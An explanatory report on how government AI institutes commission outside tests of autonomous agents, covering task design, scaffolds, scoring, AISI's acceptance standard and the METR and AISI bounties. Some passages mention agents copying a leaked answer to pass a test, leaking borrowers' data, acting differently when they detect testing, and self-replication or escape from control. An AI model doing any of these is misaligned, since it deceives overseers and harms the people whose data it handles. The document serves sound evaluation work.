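# How governments commission outside tests of autonomous AI agents: sourcing tasks, scaffolds and evaluators

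## What is an agent evaluation, and why do governments commission outsiders to build it?

An agent evaluation is a test in which an AI model works toward a goal by taking actions, such as running commands on a computer, and a tester checks whether the model reached the goal. Since 2023 several governments have set up institutes that test the most advanced models, mainly to learn whether they could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical weapon, or could escape human control. The institutes write many tests themselves, but they also get test material, software and testers from companies, universities and individual specialists.

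### From answering to acting

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines an agent as a system that uses external tools, runs in a loop and works out for itself how to reach its goal. A chatbot, by contrast, answers a question and stops.

The difference changes what a tester has to build. The documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, an open-source testing framework released in May 2024, has a short example of each kind. One is a set of factual questions. The software sends each question to the model once, and a grading model compares the reply with a reference answer. The other is a "capture the flag" exercise, a security puzzle in which the model must find a string of text hidden on a computer. The tester must supply a computer to search, tools to search it with, and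 a way for the model to see the result of each command before it issues the next.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) draws the same contrast in reinforcement learning terms. It distinguishes measuring the quality of a chatbot's single output from measuring the quality of an agent's policy, which is the rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far. A sensible first command is weak evidence of a good policy, because the agent might still delete the data with its tenth.

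### One task, from instruction to score

Suppose a library service with twelve branches runs a script every night that collects the branches' loan records and builds a table of daily totals. On 3 March the script fails, and a task writer turns the failure into a test. The *task* consists of an instruction, an environment and a scoring rule. The agent is instructed to find the cause, repair the script, rebuild the table for 1 to 7 March and leave the branches' own files alone. The environment contains the script, the files, an error log and the half-built table. It has two faults. The script stopped because one branch had renamed a column. By then it had loaded some of the 3 March records, so a careless rerun will count those loans twice.

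The *model* by itself only turns text into more text. The *scaffold*, sometimes called a harness, lets it act. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the scaffold as a set of tools, a prompting procedure and some error handling. The scaffold sends the model the instruction and a list of tools. When the reply contains a command, the scaffold passes it on for execution, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. In Inspect, the *solver* is whatever attempts the task, which can be a single call to a model or a full agent. Some UK contracts instead use "solver" to mean a worked solution that proves the task can be solved.

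Commands run inside a *sandbox*, a computing environment cut off from everything the agent should not touch. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes an arrangement in which the testing software stays outside the sandbox and sends in the commands that the model requests. The sandbox holds a copy of the loan table, so the original is unaffected if the agent wipes it.

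When the run starts, the agent prints the error log, opens the script, finds the missing column and corrects the name. It runs the script again, sees no error, and submits a message saying that the pipeline works and the table is complete. The *scorer*, which here is a small program but can also be a model or a person, ignores the message and makes three checks. It compares the rebuilt table with a hidden reference copy, runs the repaired script on an eighth day's records that the agent never had, and confirms that the branch files have not changed. Without the eighth day, an agent could pass by working out the correct totals separately and typing them into the table, with the script still broken. The total for 3 March is too high, so the run scores zero. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) treats it as basic to agent testing that the outcome is the final state of the environment,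 whatever the model may have written about it.

In a second run, the agent spots both faults but uses up its *compute budget* before it has rebuilt the table, so it also scores zero. Inspect's tutorial limits its agent to 30 messages and three submitted answers, and a tester can also cap tokens, time or cost. The two failures look the same from the scores alone, but a larger budget might well have let the second run succeed. It would probably not have helped the first, because that agent had already declared itself finished. A tester can tell the failures apart by reading the *transcript*, the full log of messages, commands and outputs.

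Transcripts matter for successful runs too. In a third run, the agent might produce a perfect table but copy borrowers' addresses into a public folder while debugging. The scorer would miss this because it doesn't check that folder. Sayash Kapoor, who researches agent evaluation, told the Associated Press in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that a test that checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a huge mistake made along the way.

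Agents do not behave identically from one run to the next, so the tester repeats the task, say ten times. Six passes give a success rate of 60%, with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10), or about 15 percentage points. Whether 60% is a lot depends on how hard the task is for people, so the tester also needs a *human baseline*. Suppose five data engineers get the same environment and two hours each, and four succeed, typically in fifty minutes. Such figures are easy to distort. The UK AI Security Institute says a tester must decide, among other things, whether the human subjects have internet access, how long they get, what incentive they have to do well and how expert they should be. If the engineers could search the web and the agent could not, the engineers would have an unfair advantage.

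The 60% is also specific to the scaffold the model ran in. A scaffold that cut long outputs short might have removed the one log line that named the missing column, and a capable model would then have failed because it lacked that information. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) therefore treats the model and scaffold together as the system under test, and reports that changing the scaffold can change an evaluation's conclusions.

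### The institutes that commission tests

Britain's institute came first. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* announced it in November 2023 as the permanent successor to the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team inside government that had begun with £100 million. It became the AI Security Institute (AISI) on 14 February 2025. AISI is not a regulator. Its founding paper rules out declaring any system "safe" and leaves release decisions to others. The paper also says the institute will run evaluations both independently and "in partnership with external organisations". AISI's *Our Research Agenda* describes it as the largest government team in the world working on AI safety and security.

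The American counterpart sits within NIST, the standards and measurement agency of the Commerce Department, and has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, NIST (2025) announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and serve as industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI systems. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new term has the same scope as the old one, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, so the centre's name does not indicate how capable the systems it tests are. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards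 for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page still lists serving as industry's contact point first in the centre's mandate. The mandate also includes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, unclassified tests of capabilities that bear on national security, and assessments of foreign systems.

CAISSI is small, and its position is unsettled. The Associated Press reported on 8 November 2026 that it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It had no permanent director at that point, and its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move there. The Associated Press also wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research, but guidance on method is still coming out.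 NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a CAISSI draft about measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks. The missing reports, which Congress asked about in August, are those on how particular systems perform.

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and, unlike the other two, enforces a law. Earlier in 2026 a member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce it. According to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, the Commission replied that the Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them from technical backgrounds. From August 2026 the Office can compel a company to supply information and, where necessary, access to a model. CAISI needs companies' consent for both, and AISI was set up to work the same way.

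These bodies meet in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Network works on common measurement methods, and it wrote its 2026 guidance particularly for third-party evaluators.

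### Why the institutes go outside

The most obvious reason to commission outsiders is the range of subjects. AISI's research agenda covers six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. When it published the agenda, the institute had built more than 80 automated evaluations for cyber misuse alone. Its benchmark on whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet had 50 tasks. Many tests of autonomy also need mock websites and networks for the agent to act in. The library task would take someone who knows data pipelines perhaps a few days to write and debug. A task set in a simulated power station needs someone who knows power stations, and an institute may have work for that person for a month and then not again for a year.

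Finding the necessary expertise is difficult. The UK AI Security Institute has hired specialists in machine learning, biology and cybersecurity from leading companies and universities, but it still relies on partners such as the National Cyber Security Centre and the Home Office for knowledge of actual threats. In 2023, the UK government observed that only a few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems, and that most such work took place inside the companies that made them. Commissioning was therefore partly a way to create suppliers, and the founding paper says that the institute aims to support private evaluators rather than compete with them.

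Time is also short, especially when an institute tests a model before its release. After its first year, AISI planned to start with automated tests that take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting, and to move on to several weeks of expert testing only if the early results were concerning. That schedule leaves very little time to design new tests, so the tasks have to exist and work before the model arrives.

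Limited staff is another reason to commission outsiders. On 30 September 2026, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* listed six teams, from agent security to chemistry and biology, and marked all of them as not hiring. This is indirect evidence, since the page doesn't give a headcount or show how many tests went unwritten. But given that CAISSI also has a budget of only $10 million, it is hard to see how it could cover its whole mandate with its own employees. The EU AI Office's safety staff, who number about 40, also have a lot of work besides testing.

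Institutes can use free, ready-made evaluations for some of their testing. Inspect comes with more than 200, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* recommends automated benchmarks especially to organisations short of time, expertise or money. These are often good enough for testing general abilities. But a public task may have been in a model's training data, and strong models may all score near the top of an old one, so an institute will also want some tasks that nobody else has. Sensitive work is a reason to build some of these in-house. The UK government held in 2023 that only governments can run evaluations touching on national security, because of the secret knowledge involved. An institute can hire a firm to build a realistic office network, but it will be more reluctant to tell the firm which attack it fears.

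### Buying a test and buying a judgement

A government can buy or borrow tasks, scaffolds and evaluators. Inspect makes it practical to get them from different sources because it keeps the data, the solver and the scorer as separate components. The library task could come from a freelance data engineer, through a bounty of the kind AISI has offered. The scaffold could be Inspect's own or a commercial coding agent such as Claude Code, which Inspect can also run. A specialist firm could run the tests under contract.

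Tasks and scaffolds are artefacts, so an institute that buys the library task receives files. Its staff can read the scoring rule, try the task on a colleague, reuse it on next year's model, and rewrite the rule if they think it too strict. When the institute hires an evaluator, it is paying for a conclusion, for instance that a model could look after a small organisation's data systems without supervision. Six passes in ten on one task do not establish that, so someone has to decide how closely the task resembles real maintenance work, whether the scaffold limited the model's performance, and how much the episode with the borrowers' addresses should count.

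The line between the two is not perfectly sharp, because every scoring rule depends on someone's judgement. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* cites a flight-booking test in which Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, found a loophole in the booking policy. The model solved the customer's problem but failed the test, because the person who wrote the scorer had decided in advance what would count as success, perhaps without imagining that case. A buyer who owns the scorer can still find that decision and reverse it, while a buyer who has only a report needs the transcripts and staff with the time and skill to read them.

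Small institutes lack staff of that kind, so the institutes with most reason to buy judgements may be the least able to check them. Published guidance helps them only partly. The Network's guidance for third-party evaluators leaves out agent evaluations and the interpretation of results. For agents, it refers readers to other documents, including NIST's draft, which covers agent systems and has a section on analysing and reporting results. After its first year, AISI judged the science too young for an independent evaluation to certify a system as safe. An institute can reasonably ask an outside evaluator only for an account of what the agent did and under which conditions, and an argued opinion about what follows.

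## What must a commissioned task contain?

*Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, by Black, Arbeid and colleagues, sets out what a task must contain before AISI will add it to its suite of tests for autonomous systems. They wrote the standard before the institute changed its name in February 2025. The supplier delivers each task as a folder of code and files, which the institute's staff then have to run and repair themselves. Some of the rules are conditions of acceptance and others are recommendations. Most guard against a particular way that a score can mislead.

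### How Inspect represents a task

Every submission must run in Inspect, where a task is a short program that combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer. For the library task, the dataset could be a single sample containing the instruction to repair the script and rebuild the table, a target for the scorer to compare the result with, and the files Inspect copies into the sandbox.

A task also comes with a default solver. According to *Tasks*, a page of UK AISI's Inspect documentation, a tester can change the solver, the sandbox and the compute budget when starting a run, without editing the task. Replacing the dataset or the scorer takes extra code. So an institute that commissions a task is paying mainly for the sample, the environment and the scoring rule.

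Some preparation has to happen whichever agent is running. The library sandbox, for instance, needs a table into which the script has already loaded part of the 3 March records. If the task author wrote that step into the default solver, a tester who swapped in another agent would lose both the step and the harder of the task's two faults. Inspect has a separate setup stage for such steps that runs before any solver.

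The scorer receives the state of the finished run and the target, and returns a value. The default conversion in UK AISI's *Custom Scorers* counts "correct" as 1, "partial" as 0.5, and "incorrect", "no answer" and any word Inspect does not recognise as 0. If the library scorer returned "pass" for a perfect table, Inspect would record every success as a failure, with no crash to alert the tester.

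A score of zero should mean that the model failed, so Inspect separates the model's failures from runs in which the test itself broke. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four samples. The model gets one right and one wrong, the scorer crashes on the third, and a grading model returns no readable verdict on the fourth. Inspect reports 50% accuracy, because it counts only the first two samples, and records the other two separately. If the crash had instead come while the model was still working, and the tester had set Inspect to score unfinished attempts, that sample would probably count as wrong and accuracy would drop to one in three. Both figures are legitimate, but a buyer needs to know which one a supplier has reported.

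### What AISI requires

The author fills in a template repository, putting files for the sandbox in an assets folder. The code must pass automated checks on its formatting and its type annotations, which declare what kind of data each function takes and returns. These checks catch errors such as passing text to a function that expects a date, which might otherwise stop the scorer halfway through a run, but they have little to do with whether the test is a good one.

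The README file must include a canary string, a long random code that should occur nowhere else. If a model can reproduce the code, the repository was probably in its training data, and a high score may reflect memorization. A canary cannot prevent a leak, and it will not reveal one that comes from a blog post describing the task and its solution without the code.

AISI maintains a task once it has accepted it, so Black and colleagues require a file of notes for future maintainers and structured metadata that AISI's software can read. Without maintenance, a download link can go dead, for example, and agents begin to fail for reasons unrelated to their ability. Repairs can also affect results, because a corrected scorer can give the same behaviour a different score. In *How to create a new task*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents for dangerous capabilities, advises against meaningful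 changes to a task that others already have and suggests making a new one instead. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends numbered versions, with a new major number for any significant change in design, so that testers can trace each result to the exact test that produced it.

Scoring must be fully automatic. This avoids differences between human graders and inconsistency in one grader's scores from day to day. It also lets the institute repeat a task many times at little cost.

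The author also has to show that the task is possible. The submission must include an Inspect log in which a frontier model or a human completes at least one sample, with a log for each category if the evaluation has distinct categories. Every model would score zero on a task with a missing file, so the scores alone wouldn't distinguish it from a very hard task. A person can produce the log using what the UK AI Security Institute calls a Human Agent, an Inspect solver that lets a human do the task. The author must also run the evaluation on a frontier model and check the logs for failed model calls and broken tools, which would unfairly lower the model's score.

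Custom tools and scorers need unit tests, small programs that give a component a known input and check its output. The library scorer should return 1 for a correct table with a working script, and 0 for either a table that counts the 3 March loans twice or a correct table with a script that still fails. If the task fetches data from outside, another test must confirm that the data arrive.

Finally, to protect other people, a task must not encourage the agent to do anything unsafe, illegal or unethical in the real world. Task writers who want to test a dangerous ability can simulate the target or test a component skill. METR's *Desiderata*, a guide for its own task writers, contains the same prohibition and adds that a task should ideally look harmless. A well-behaved model may refuse a task that looks criminal, and the tester then learns nothing about its ability. In one of METR's examples,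 the agent must retrain a language model that refuses illegal requests so that it will help with crimes. METR suggests using a model that refuses to discuss mathematics instead. The technical work is much the same, but the tester has to assume that skill at the harmless task carries over to the harmful one.

### What AISI recommends

Black and colleagues recommend a pass-or-fail result as the main score, with extra scorers for detail. In the library task, an agent that corrects the column name and carelessly reruns the script gets six of the seven daily totals right. An average over the days would give it 86%, although the table is wrong and the agent missed the harder fault. A pass-or-fail score gives it zero, and an extra scorer can record the six correct days. METR preferred graded scores between 0 and 1, provided they match the difficulty of what the agent has done. By that rule the careless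 agent might deserve 0.3. Graded scores give earlier warning that models are getting close to solving a task, but unlike pass-or-fail scores, they require someone to decide how much the easy half is worth.

The standard is stricter about grading by models than Inspect, the software it relies on. UK AISI's *Model Grading* describes model graders as well suited to open-ended answers. Black and colleagues would use them only to check whether an answer matches a known correct one, and they discourage numerical ratings from models because these have known problems of accuracy and bias. In one example in Inspect's tutorial, the model under test grades its own answers unless the tester names another. For projects that use a model to judge which of several systems is better, UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations*, written for the public Inspect Evals collection, suggests starting with 50 to 100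 labels from humans or a stronger judge and checking whether the ranking holds. Ordinary error bars measure only sampling noise, so they do not reveal a judge that weighs criteria wrongly.

Several recommendations are meant to keep a task's behavior consistent over time. Task authors should use a fixed version of every piece of software, replace live websites with static copies, and avoid any step that a person has to perform by hand. Otherwise, a software update could change a model's score.

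A task should also measure a single capability robustly. Black and colleagues give the example of an overly strict answer format, which can make a model look less able than it is. Inspect's standard text-matching scorers count an answer in the wrong format as incorrect, so a model can lose marks because the format was badly explained. Limits on the number of turns can also make a model look less able. Under the guidance for the public collection, authors should let a capable model attempt the task and see how many turns it needs before setting a cap. They should use Inspect's basic agent by default and write a custom one only if it would materially improve performance.

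The recommendation for long tasks is to add subtasks, because a score of zero on a twenty-hour project does not show whether the agent failed in the first hour or the last. The library task could have one subtask that starts with an intact table and a broken column name, and another that starts with the column fixed and the 3 March records half loaded. Authors should also keep the complete task, because an agent that can do each part may still fail the whole. An agent that completes each of three independent steps 80% of the time will complete all three only about half the time.

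Before building a task, the task writer should ask an expert how they would do the job. Experts often have tools and habits that make a task much easier than it looks to an outsider. To remove duplicate rows from the data loaded for 3 March, for example, a data engineer might delete that day's data and load it again, which takes two commands. A task writer who did not know this might expect a long search for the duplicates and rate the task as far harder than it is. Asking an expert also helps the writer judge how long the task will be useful, since Black and colleagues want tasks that models will not have mastered within 12 to 24 months.

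### The library task under review

A supplier first makes a private copy of AISI's template repository, installs it and opens a branch (a separate line of changes) for the new evaluation. They run the test program and correct their work until everything passes, with help from AISI's developers if something is unclear. Then they invite an AISI reviewer into the private copy and open a pull request there, which is a formal proposal to merge the branch into the main version. After approval, AISI moves the evaluation into its own private repository, so the task never has to appear in public. According to UK AISI's *Evaluation Checklist*, a human maintainer also reviews each submission to the public collection, but anyone can read the accepted ones.

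Suppose a freelance data engineer sends in a first draft of the library task. The assets folder contains the script, the branch files, the error log and the half-built table. It also contains the finished table, which the engineer used for debugging. The scorer sends the agent's closing message to a grading model, which rates the repair out of ten, and seven or more is a pass. Each run begins by downloading the newest version of a data-processing package. The engineer includes a log in which a frontier model scored nine, as evidence that the task is possible.

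The log formally meets the condition, but the reviewer sees in it that the model found the finished table with its second command and copied it over the half-built one. A leaked answer makes it easier to produce evidence that a task is solvable, so that evidence alone will never expose the leak. Irregular, a firm that builds AI evaluations, treats the search for unintended easier ways to pass as a normal part of quality assurance in its *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites*. Black and colleagues require authors to read logs for technical failures but have no separate rule about shortcuts, so catching this one depends largely on the reviewer.

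The draft also breaches the conditions by having no unit tests for its scorer. The engineer writes one that gives the scorer a confident message about a table that counts the 3 March loans twice. The grading model gives the message eight out of ten because it never sees the table.

To repair the draft, the engineer moves the finished table out of the assets folder and keeps it with the scoring code, outside the sandbox. A small program replaces the grading model. It compares the rebuilt table with the finished one and also checks the script and the branch files. The engineer gives the package a fixed version number, then solves the task by hand, and the new log shows a pass.

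The one remaining defect is that the instruction does not mention sorting. The program compares the two tables row by row, and the engineer always sorts by date and then by branch, so an agent that sorted by branch first would fail even if every total were correct. The engineer is unlikely to notice the omission because they have never sorted the table any other way.

### A second person tries the task

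Someone who had not written the task might well have found that defect on the first attempt. AISI's condition allows the author to be the human in the log, but METR's *Quality Assurance* does not. METR paid outsiders for tasks until November 2024, and in most cases a task qualified only after someone other than its author had tried it. That person had to be reasonably skilled in the field, know nothing about the solution beyond the prompt, and work with the same files and software as an agent.

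The tester times the work, pausing the clock for breaks and long-running programs, and notes progress about every half hour. In programming tasks they also save their work frequently, and METR can later use these saved states as starting points for easier versions of the task. Afterwards they answer written questions about the task. This process gives a rough measure of difficulty and helps check for bugs. It is not a proper human baseline, because only one person does the task and METR encouraged that person to use AI tools.

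METR's Task Standard, the format in which outsiders built these tasks, offers some protection against the engineer's other mistake. The demonstration task in METR's *Setup* is to add two numbers. The agent works in one folder of a container, an isolated environment on the computer, and its user account cannot open the folder holding the code that defines and scores the task. The agent writes its answer to a file, and the scoring code returns a number. Tasks that share code form a family. According to METR's *Implementation*, a version that only drops some requirements needs no new human test, but one with a different starting point or goal does. The engineer's original test would therefore still count if the task asked only for 1 to 5 March, but a version in which the column is already fixed would need a new test.

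A full run takes a long time, because METR wanted tasks that would take a professional at least six hours, and some that would take more than twenty. It therefore made two exceptions. For a task that someone has already validated, such as a homework assignment that the author once completed, the author only has to record its origin, the skill it calls for and the time it took, then start it in a container and submit a wrong solution, a partly correct one and the best one available, to confirm that each gets the expected score. For a very long task, the second person can read the instructions, look through the files, describe how they would proceed and estimate how long the work would take. The author may give them hints or part of the solution. This check catches confusing instructions and missing files, but it could easily miss a fault that appears only in the fifteenth hour.

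METR also offered to comment on a written specification before the author built anything, as its *Specification* describes. A flawed scoring idea, like the engineer's rating out of ten, is much easier to drop at that stage than after several days of coding.

A log or a human trial records one success on one version of the task. Inspect can apply a new scorer to an old log, but if AISI's maintainers later change the environment, the log cannot show whether the task is still solvable. Some other formats include a worked solution that maintainers can rerun. In Harbor, a framework for agent tasks, the author can supply a script that completes the task. *Task Format*, by Meridian Labs, which develops Inspect with AISI, explains how Inspect can run that script as a solver to check that everything still works. But Inspect ignores the time limit that a Harbor task sets for the agent, so a tester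 who does not set a new limit may give the agent more time than the author intended.

The choice of format matters less than it did. METR built Vivaria to run Task Standard tasks, but METR's *Vivaria* says the organisation is moving its own testing to Inspect and recommends Inspect for new projects. In UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, published in June 2026, a METR engineer calls Inspect "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations. A commissioner could add METR's trial by a second person to AISI's conditions without changing any software. For short tasks, where a trial takes an hour or two, there seems to be little reason not to.

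### What acceptance leaves open

A task that meets these requirements runs reliably, and a person or a model has solved at least part of it. Its score still may not reflect danger in the real world. The Network distinguishes construct validity (whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure) from external validity (whether results under test conditions carry over to real ones). It also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. AISI's rules do a lot for reproducibility, and they help with internal validity by removing defects that would distort the score. For external validity, the most useful rule is probably the optional advice to consult an expert.

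Static websites, simulated targets and a sealed sandbox keep a task repeatable and harmless, but they can also make it less realistic and easier to recognize as a test. The Network warns that models may behave differently when they detect signs of testing, and that a model may have detected them even if its output doesn't mention them.

Task writers at METR had to consider directly how relevant a task was to danger. Ideally, either success on a task should be alarming or failure should be reassuring. The library task would do poorly on this criterion. An agent's ability to repair a loan table is not alarming, and an agent that counts some loans twice might still be good at breaking into networks. Black and colleagues' standard has no heading for threat relevance, but UK AISI's advice on question-and-answer tests is that each question should be relevant to a risk model, an account of how harm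 could occur.

METR argues that ordinary work should be included because danger is hard to rule out in an agent that can carry out many different expert projects lasting several days. On this view, the library task has some value as one of a hundred tasks spread over many fields and levels of difficulty. The evidence then comes from the whole collection, and checking individual tasks cannot establish that the collection is a fair sample of what matters.

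Requiring automatic scoring can narrow what a suite tests. The Network cautions that a decision to automate creates pressure to test whatever a machine can easily score. It advises evaluators to make that decision deliberately and to compare automatic scores with human judgements on a sample. METR's own guide shows this pressure, even though METR accepted some manual scoring. The guide suggests that a task should ask for a payment system that passes automated tests instead of a video game that humans can play, although the two call for different skills. It also warns that METR is unlikely to accept tasks about persuading people, because persuasion is so hard to evaluate objectively, while acknowledging that persuasion matters for many of the threats METR has in mind. AISI accepts only tasks that can be scored automatically, so even a very dangerous ability is left out of its suite if only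 a human can judge it.

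## How do bounties and volunteers supply tasks?

Once an institute has decided what makes a task acceptable, it needs people to write some. It can offer a bounty, which is a payment open to anyone whose task meets the requirements. A bounty could reach specialists the institute has never heard of. The institute can also rely on volunteers, who have mostly adapted tests that other researchers had already published.

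### METR's bounty

METR's bounty came before AISI's, and AISI thanked METR for its help when announcing its own. METR asked for ideas, detailed specifications and finished, tested tasks. In an early call, it asked for work that would take a professional more than two hours, and it later raised that minimum to six.

METR offered $300 per finished task for each hour a professional would need to complete it, and possibly more if the task was particularly valuable. A six-hour task would earn $1,800. METR paid out more than $100,000 in all, but its guide doesn't give the number of tasks. At the standard rate, $100,000 would buy tasks totaling about 330 hours of professional work, which could mean 55 six-hour tasks or 17 twenty-hour ones.

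Contributors built the tasks on their own computers, so METR had to trust them to keep the solutions out of models' training data. It told them not to post anything about a task on the public web, to make any cloud files private, and to turn off ChatGPT's chat history. It also told them to avoid other AI assistants unless they were sure the companies behind them would not train on the conversations, but it had no obvious way to check whether they followed these instructions.

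The bounty closed to new submissions on 18 November 2024. METR's *Pausing the Bounty* gives no reason, but it invites people who still want to build tasks to get in touch about paid contract work. METR may have come to prefer paying people it knows for work agreed in advance.

### AISI's bounty

AISI launched its bounty on 5 November 2024, less than two weeks before METR closed its own. It wanted tests of whether a model can carry out risky work independently, and its example of a risk was a system that copies itself across the internet. It also offered to buy or license scaffolds.

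*Bounty programme for novel evaluations and agent scaffolding* (Wang, Arbeid and colleagues) set a deadline of 30 November and left the size of payments to AISI's discretion. AISI later extended the deadline to 14 December, citing higher-than-expected interest, and published indicative prices.

In the first stage, applicants sent only a design, which a member of AISI's technical staff reviewed. AISI planned to respond by 19 January 2025. Applicants who went on to build an evaluation received £2,000 for computing costs and agreed a timetable with AISI, which commented on their work as it progressed. AISI also offered to match applicants who had similar ideas, and to tell people as early as it could how likely they were to win. The final deadline was 15 March 2025, but AISI hoped to have most of the work a month earlier. An applicant who heard back on 19 January would have had eight weeks to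 build the task, or four to meet AISI's preferred date.

AISI made the main payment only if the finished task met its criteria. It expected to pay £100–200 per hour of development, or £3,000–15,000 for a successful task, and more for exceptional work. The lower total equals 30 hours at £100 per hour, and the higher equals 75 hours at £200.

Not every applicant understood the two stages. *Getting started with model evaluations*, a post on a personal blog, describes how someone with little experience of Inspect found the bounty two days before the deadline. The blogger installed the software and ran its example code before noticing that the first stage required only a design, and by the end of the post was still unsure whether a few prompts that made a model fail would count as an evaluation. This is only one anecdote, but an open call is bound to attract some inexperienced applicants, and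 AISI's staff had to review their applications as well as the specialists'.

### What the two payment rules encourage

METR paid according to how long a task takes to do, and AISI mainly according to how long it takes to build. For a task that would take a professional eight hours to do and its author forty hours to build, METR would pay $2,400 and AISI £4,000–8,000.

The table adds three cases with invented but plausible hours. The library task takes a data engineer 50 minutes to do and takes its author three working days to build. The second case is a 20-hour project that the author did at work and can turn into a task in 15 hours. The third is a simulated power station that takes 75 hours to build and has a fault that an engineer can find and fix in 2 hours.

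| Task | Hours to do | Hours to build | METR's rate | AISI's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 8 | 40 | $2,400 | £4,000–8,000 |
| Library task | 50 minutes | 24 | $250 | £2,400–4,800 |
| Repackaged work project | 20 | 15 | $6,000 | £1,500–3,000 |
| Simulated power station | 2 | 75 | $600 | £7,500–15,000 |

At about $1.25 to the pound, AISI's rate is $125–250 per hour of building. AISI therefore pays more than METR if a task takes over 2.4 times as long to build as to do, and less if it takes under 1.2 times as long. Between those ratios, which of them pays more depends on where AISI sets the rate within its range.

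METR's rule encourages authors to look for long pieces of work that take little time to package. That suited METR, which wanted long tasks and probably would have rejected the library task and the power station as too short anyway. But the forty-hour task pays its author only $60 per hour of building, and an extra day spent on a better scorer adds to the payment only if METR would otherwise have rejected the task. Authors also gain by overestimating how long a professional would need, though METR could compare the estimate with the time its second person took.

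AISI's rule makes it worthwhile to build the power station, but authors may also make environments more elaborate than the test requires, or take longer than they need to. AISI had some protection because it saw the design in advance and based payment on the development time "required" and on its judging criteria. It still had to estimate how long the work should take. How long a professional takes to do a finished task is easier to check, since the buyer can ask someone to do it.

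Both bounties left most of the financial risk with task authors. If half of the tasks that reached AISI's second stage had failed, a forty-hour task would have had an expected payment of £2,000–4,000, or £50–100 an hour, plus the money for compute. This might appeal to an enthusiast or someone hoping to enter the field, but a security consultant with plenty of clients would more likely want a contract.

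### Did the evaluation sourcing fund pay for AISI's bounty?

AISI had a separate and larger sum for obtaining evaluations. According to Contracts Finder (2025), the UK government's database of public contracts, on 21 October 2024 AISI awarded Smarter Society, a small London company, a £2.3 million contract to administer a fund for external evaluations. AISI wanted the fund in order "to massively increase the number of evaluations in our suite". The government did not publish the notice until October 2025. A copy on Stotles, a commercial site that tracks public tenders, is titled *AISI Evaluation Sourcing Fund Administration*.

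This fund could plausibly have paid for the bounty, but the records do not establish a link. The contract began two weeks before the bounty opened and ended on 31 March 2025, sixteen days after the submission deadline. AISI would also have had good reason to hire an administrator if it expected to pay dozens of individuals. However, the contract notice does not mention the bounty, and the bounty page does not mention Smarter Society or the fund. The notice also refers to AISI's research on refusals and jailbreaks (whether models turn down harmful requests, and how users get round those refusals), which the bounty did not cover.

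The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI's parent department, publishes its payments over £25,000. Its list for January 2025 shows payments from AISI's budget to the consultancy Deloitte and the law firm Dentons, but none to Smarter Society. The absence is weak evidence, since the contract ran for more than five months and the company could have been paid in another month. Even a payment to Smarter Society would not show whom it paid in turn.

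The notice also does not separate the company's fee from any money it was to pass on. At the bounty's indicative prices, £2.3 million would buy about 150 to 770 tasks, but neither figure can be taken as the size of the bounty.

### What the bounties produced

AISI does not appear to have published how many people applied, how many tasks it accepted, how much it paid, or whether it used any of the tasks in published work. It said only that "higher-than-expected interest" led it to extend the deadline. In 2025 it built a benchmark for early signs of self-replication, a subject the bounty also covered, but that overlap does not show that the benchmark includes bounty tasks. So there is no public basis for judging whether the bounty was good value.

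*Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a later bounty, which the research group Palisade ran from 5 August to 9 September 2025. Palisade received 295 submissions and gave awards to nine of them (3%). The awards ranged from $250 to $1,000 and totalled $3,750.

Palisade wanted vivid examples of AI agents misbehaving, and "viral potential" was among its criteria. AISI wanted reliable tests of ability and offered much more money, so its yield could have been far higher. Still, Palisade received about 33 submissions for every award, which shows how much sorting an open call can require. Its staff could automate some of this work because each entry came with an environment in which they could run an agent. A language model could then search the logs for genuine misbehaviour before humans analysed the results.

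Staff had to read the designs submitted in the first stage of AISI's bounty. If AISI had received 300 designs and spent an hour on each, the reading would have taken one person about eight working weeks. AISI planned to respond within five weeks of the extended deadline, over Christmas. A bounty therefore uses some of the staff time it is meant to save, including time spent on rejected applications that add no tasks.

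### Inspect Evals and its volunteers

Eight days after launching the bounty, UK AISI announced Inspect Evals, a public collection of evaluations that run in Inspect. It created the collection with Arcadia Impact, a London organisation that now manages it, and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre. In *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) describe how they ran it for the first eight months. Volunteers mainly take benchmarks from published papers and make them work in Inspect.

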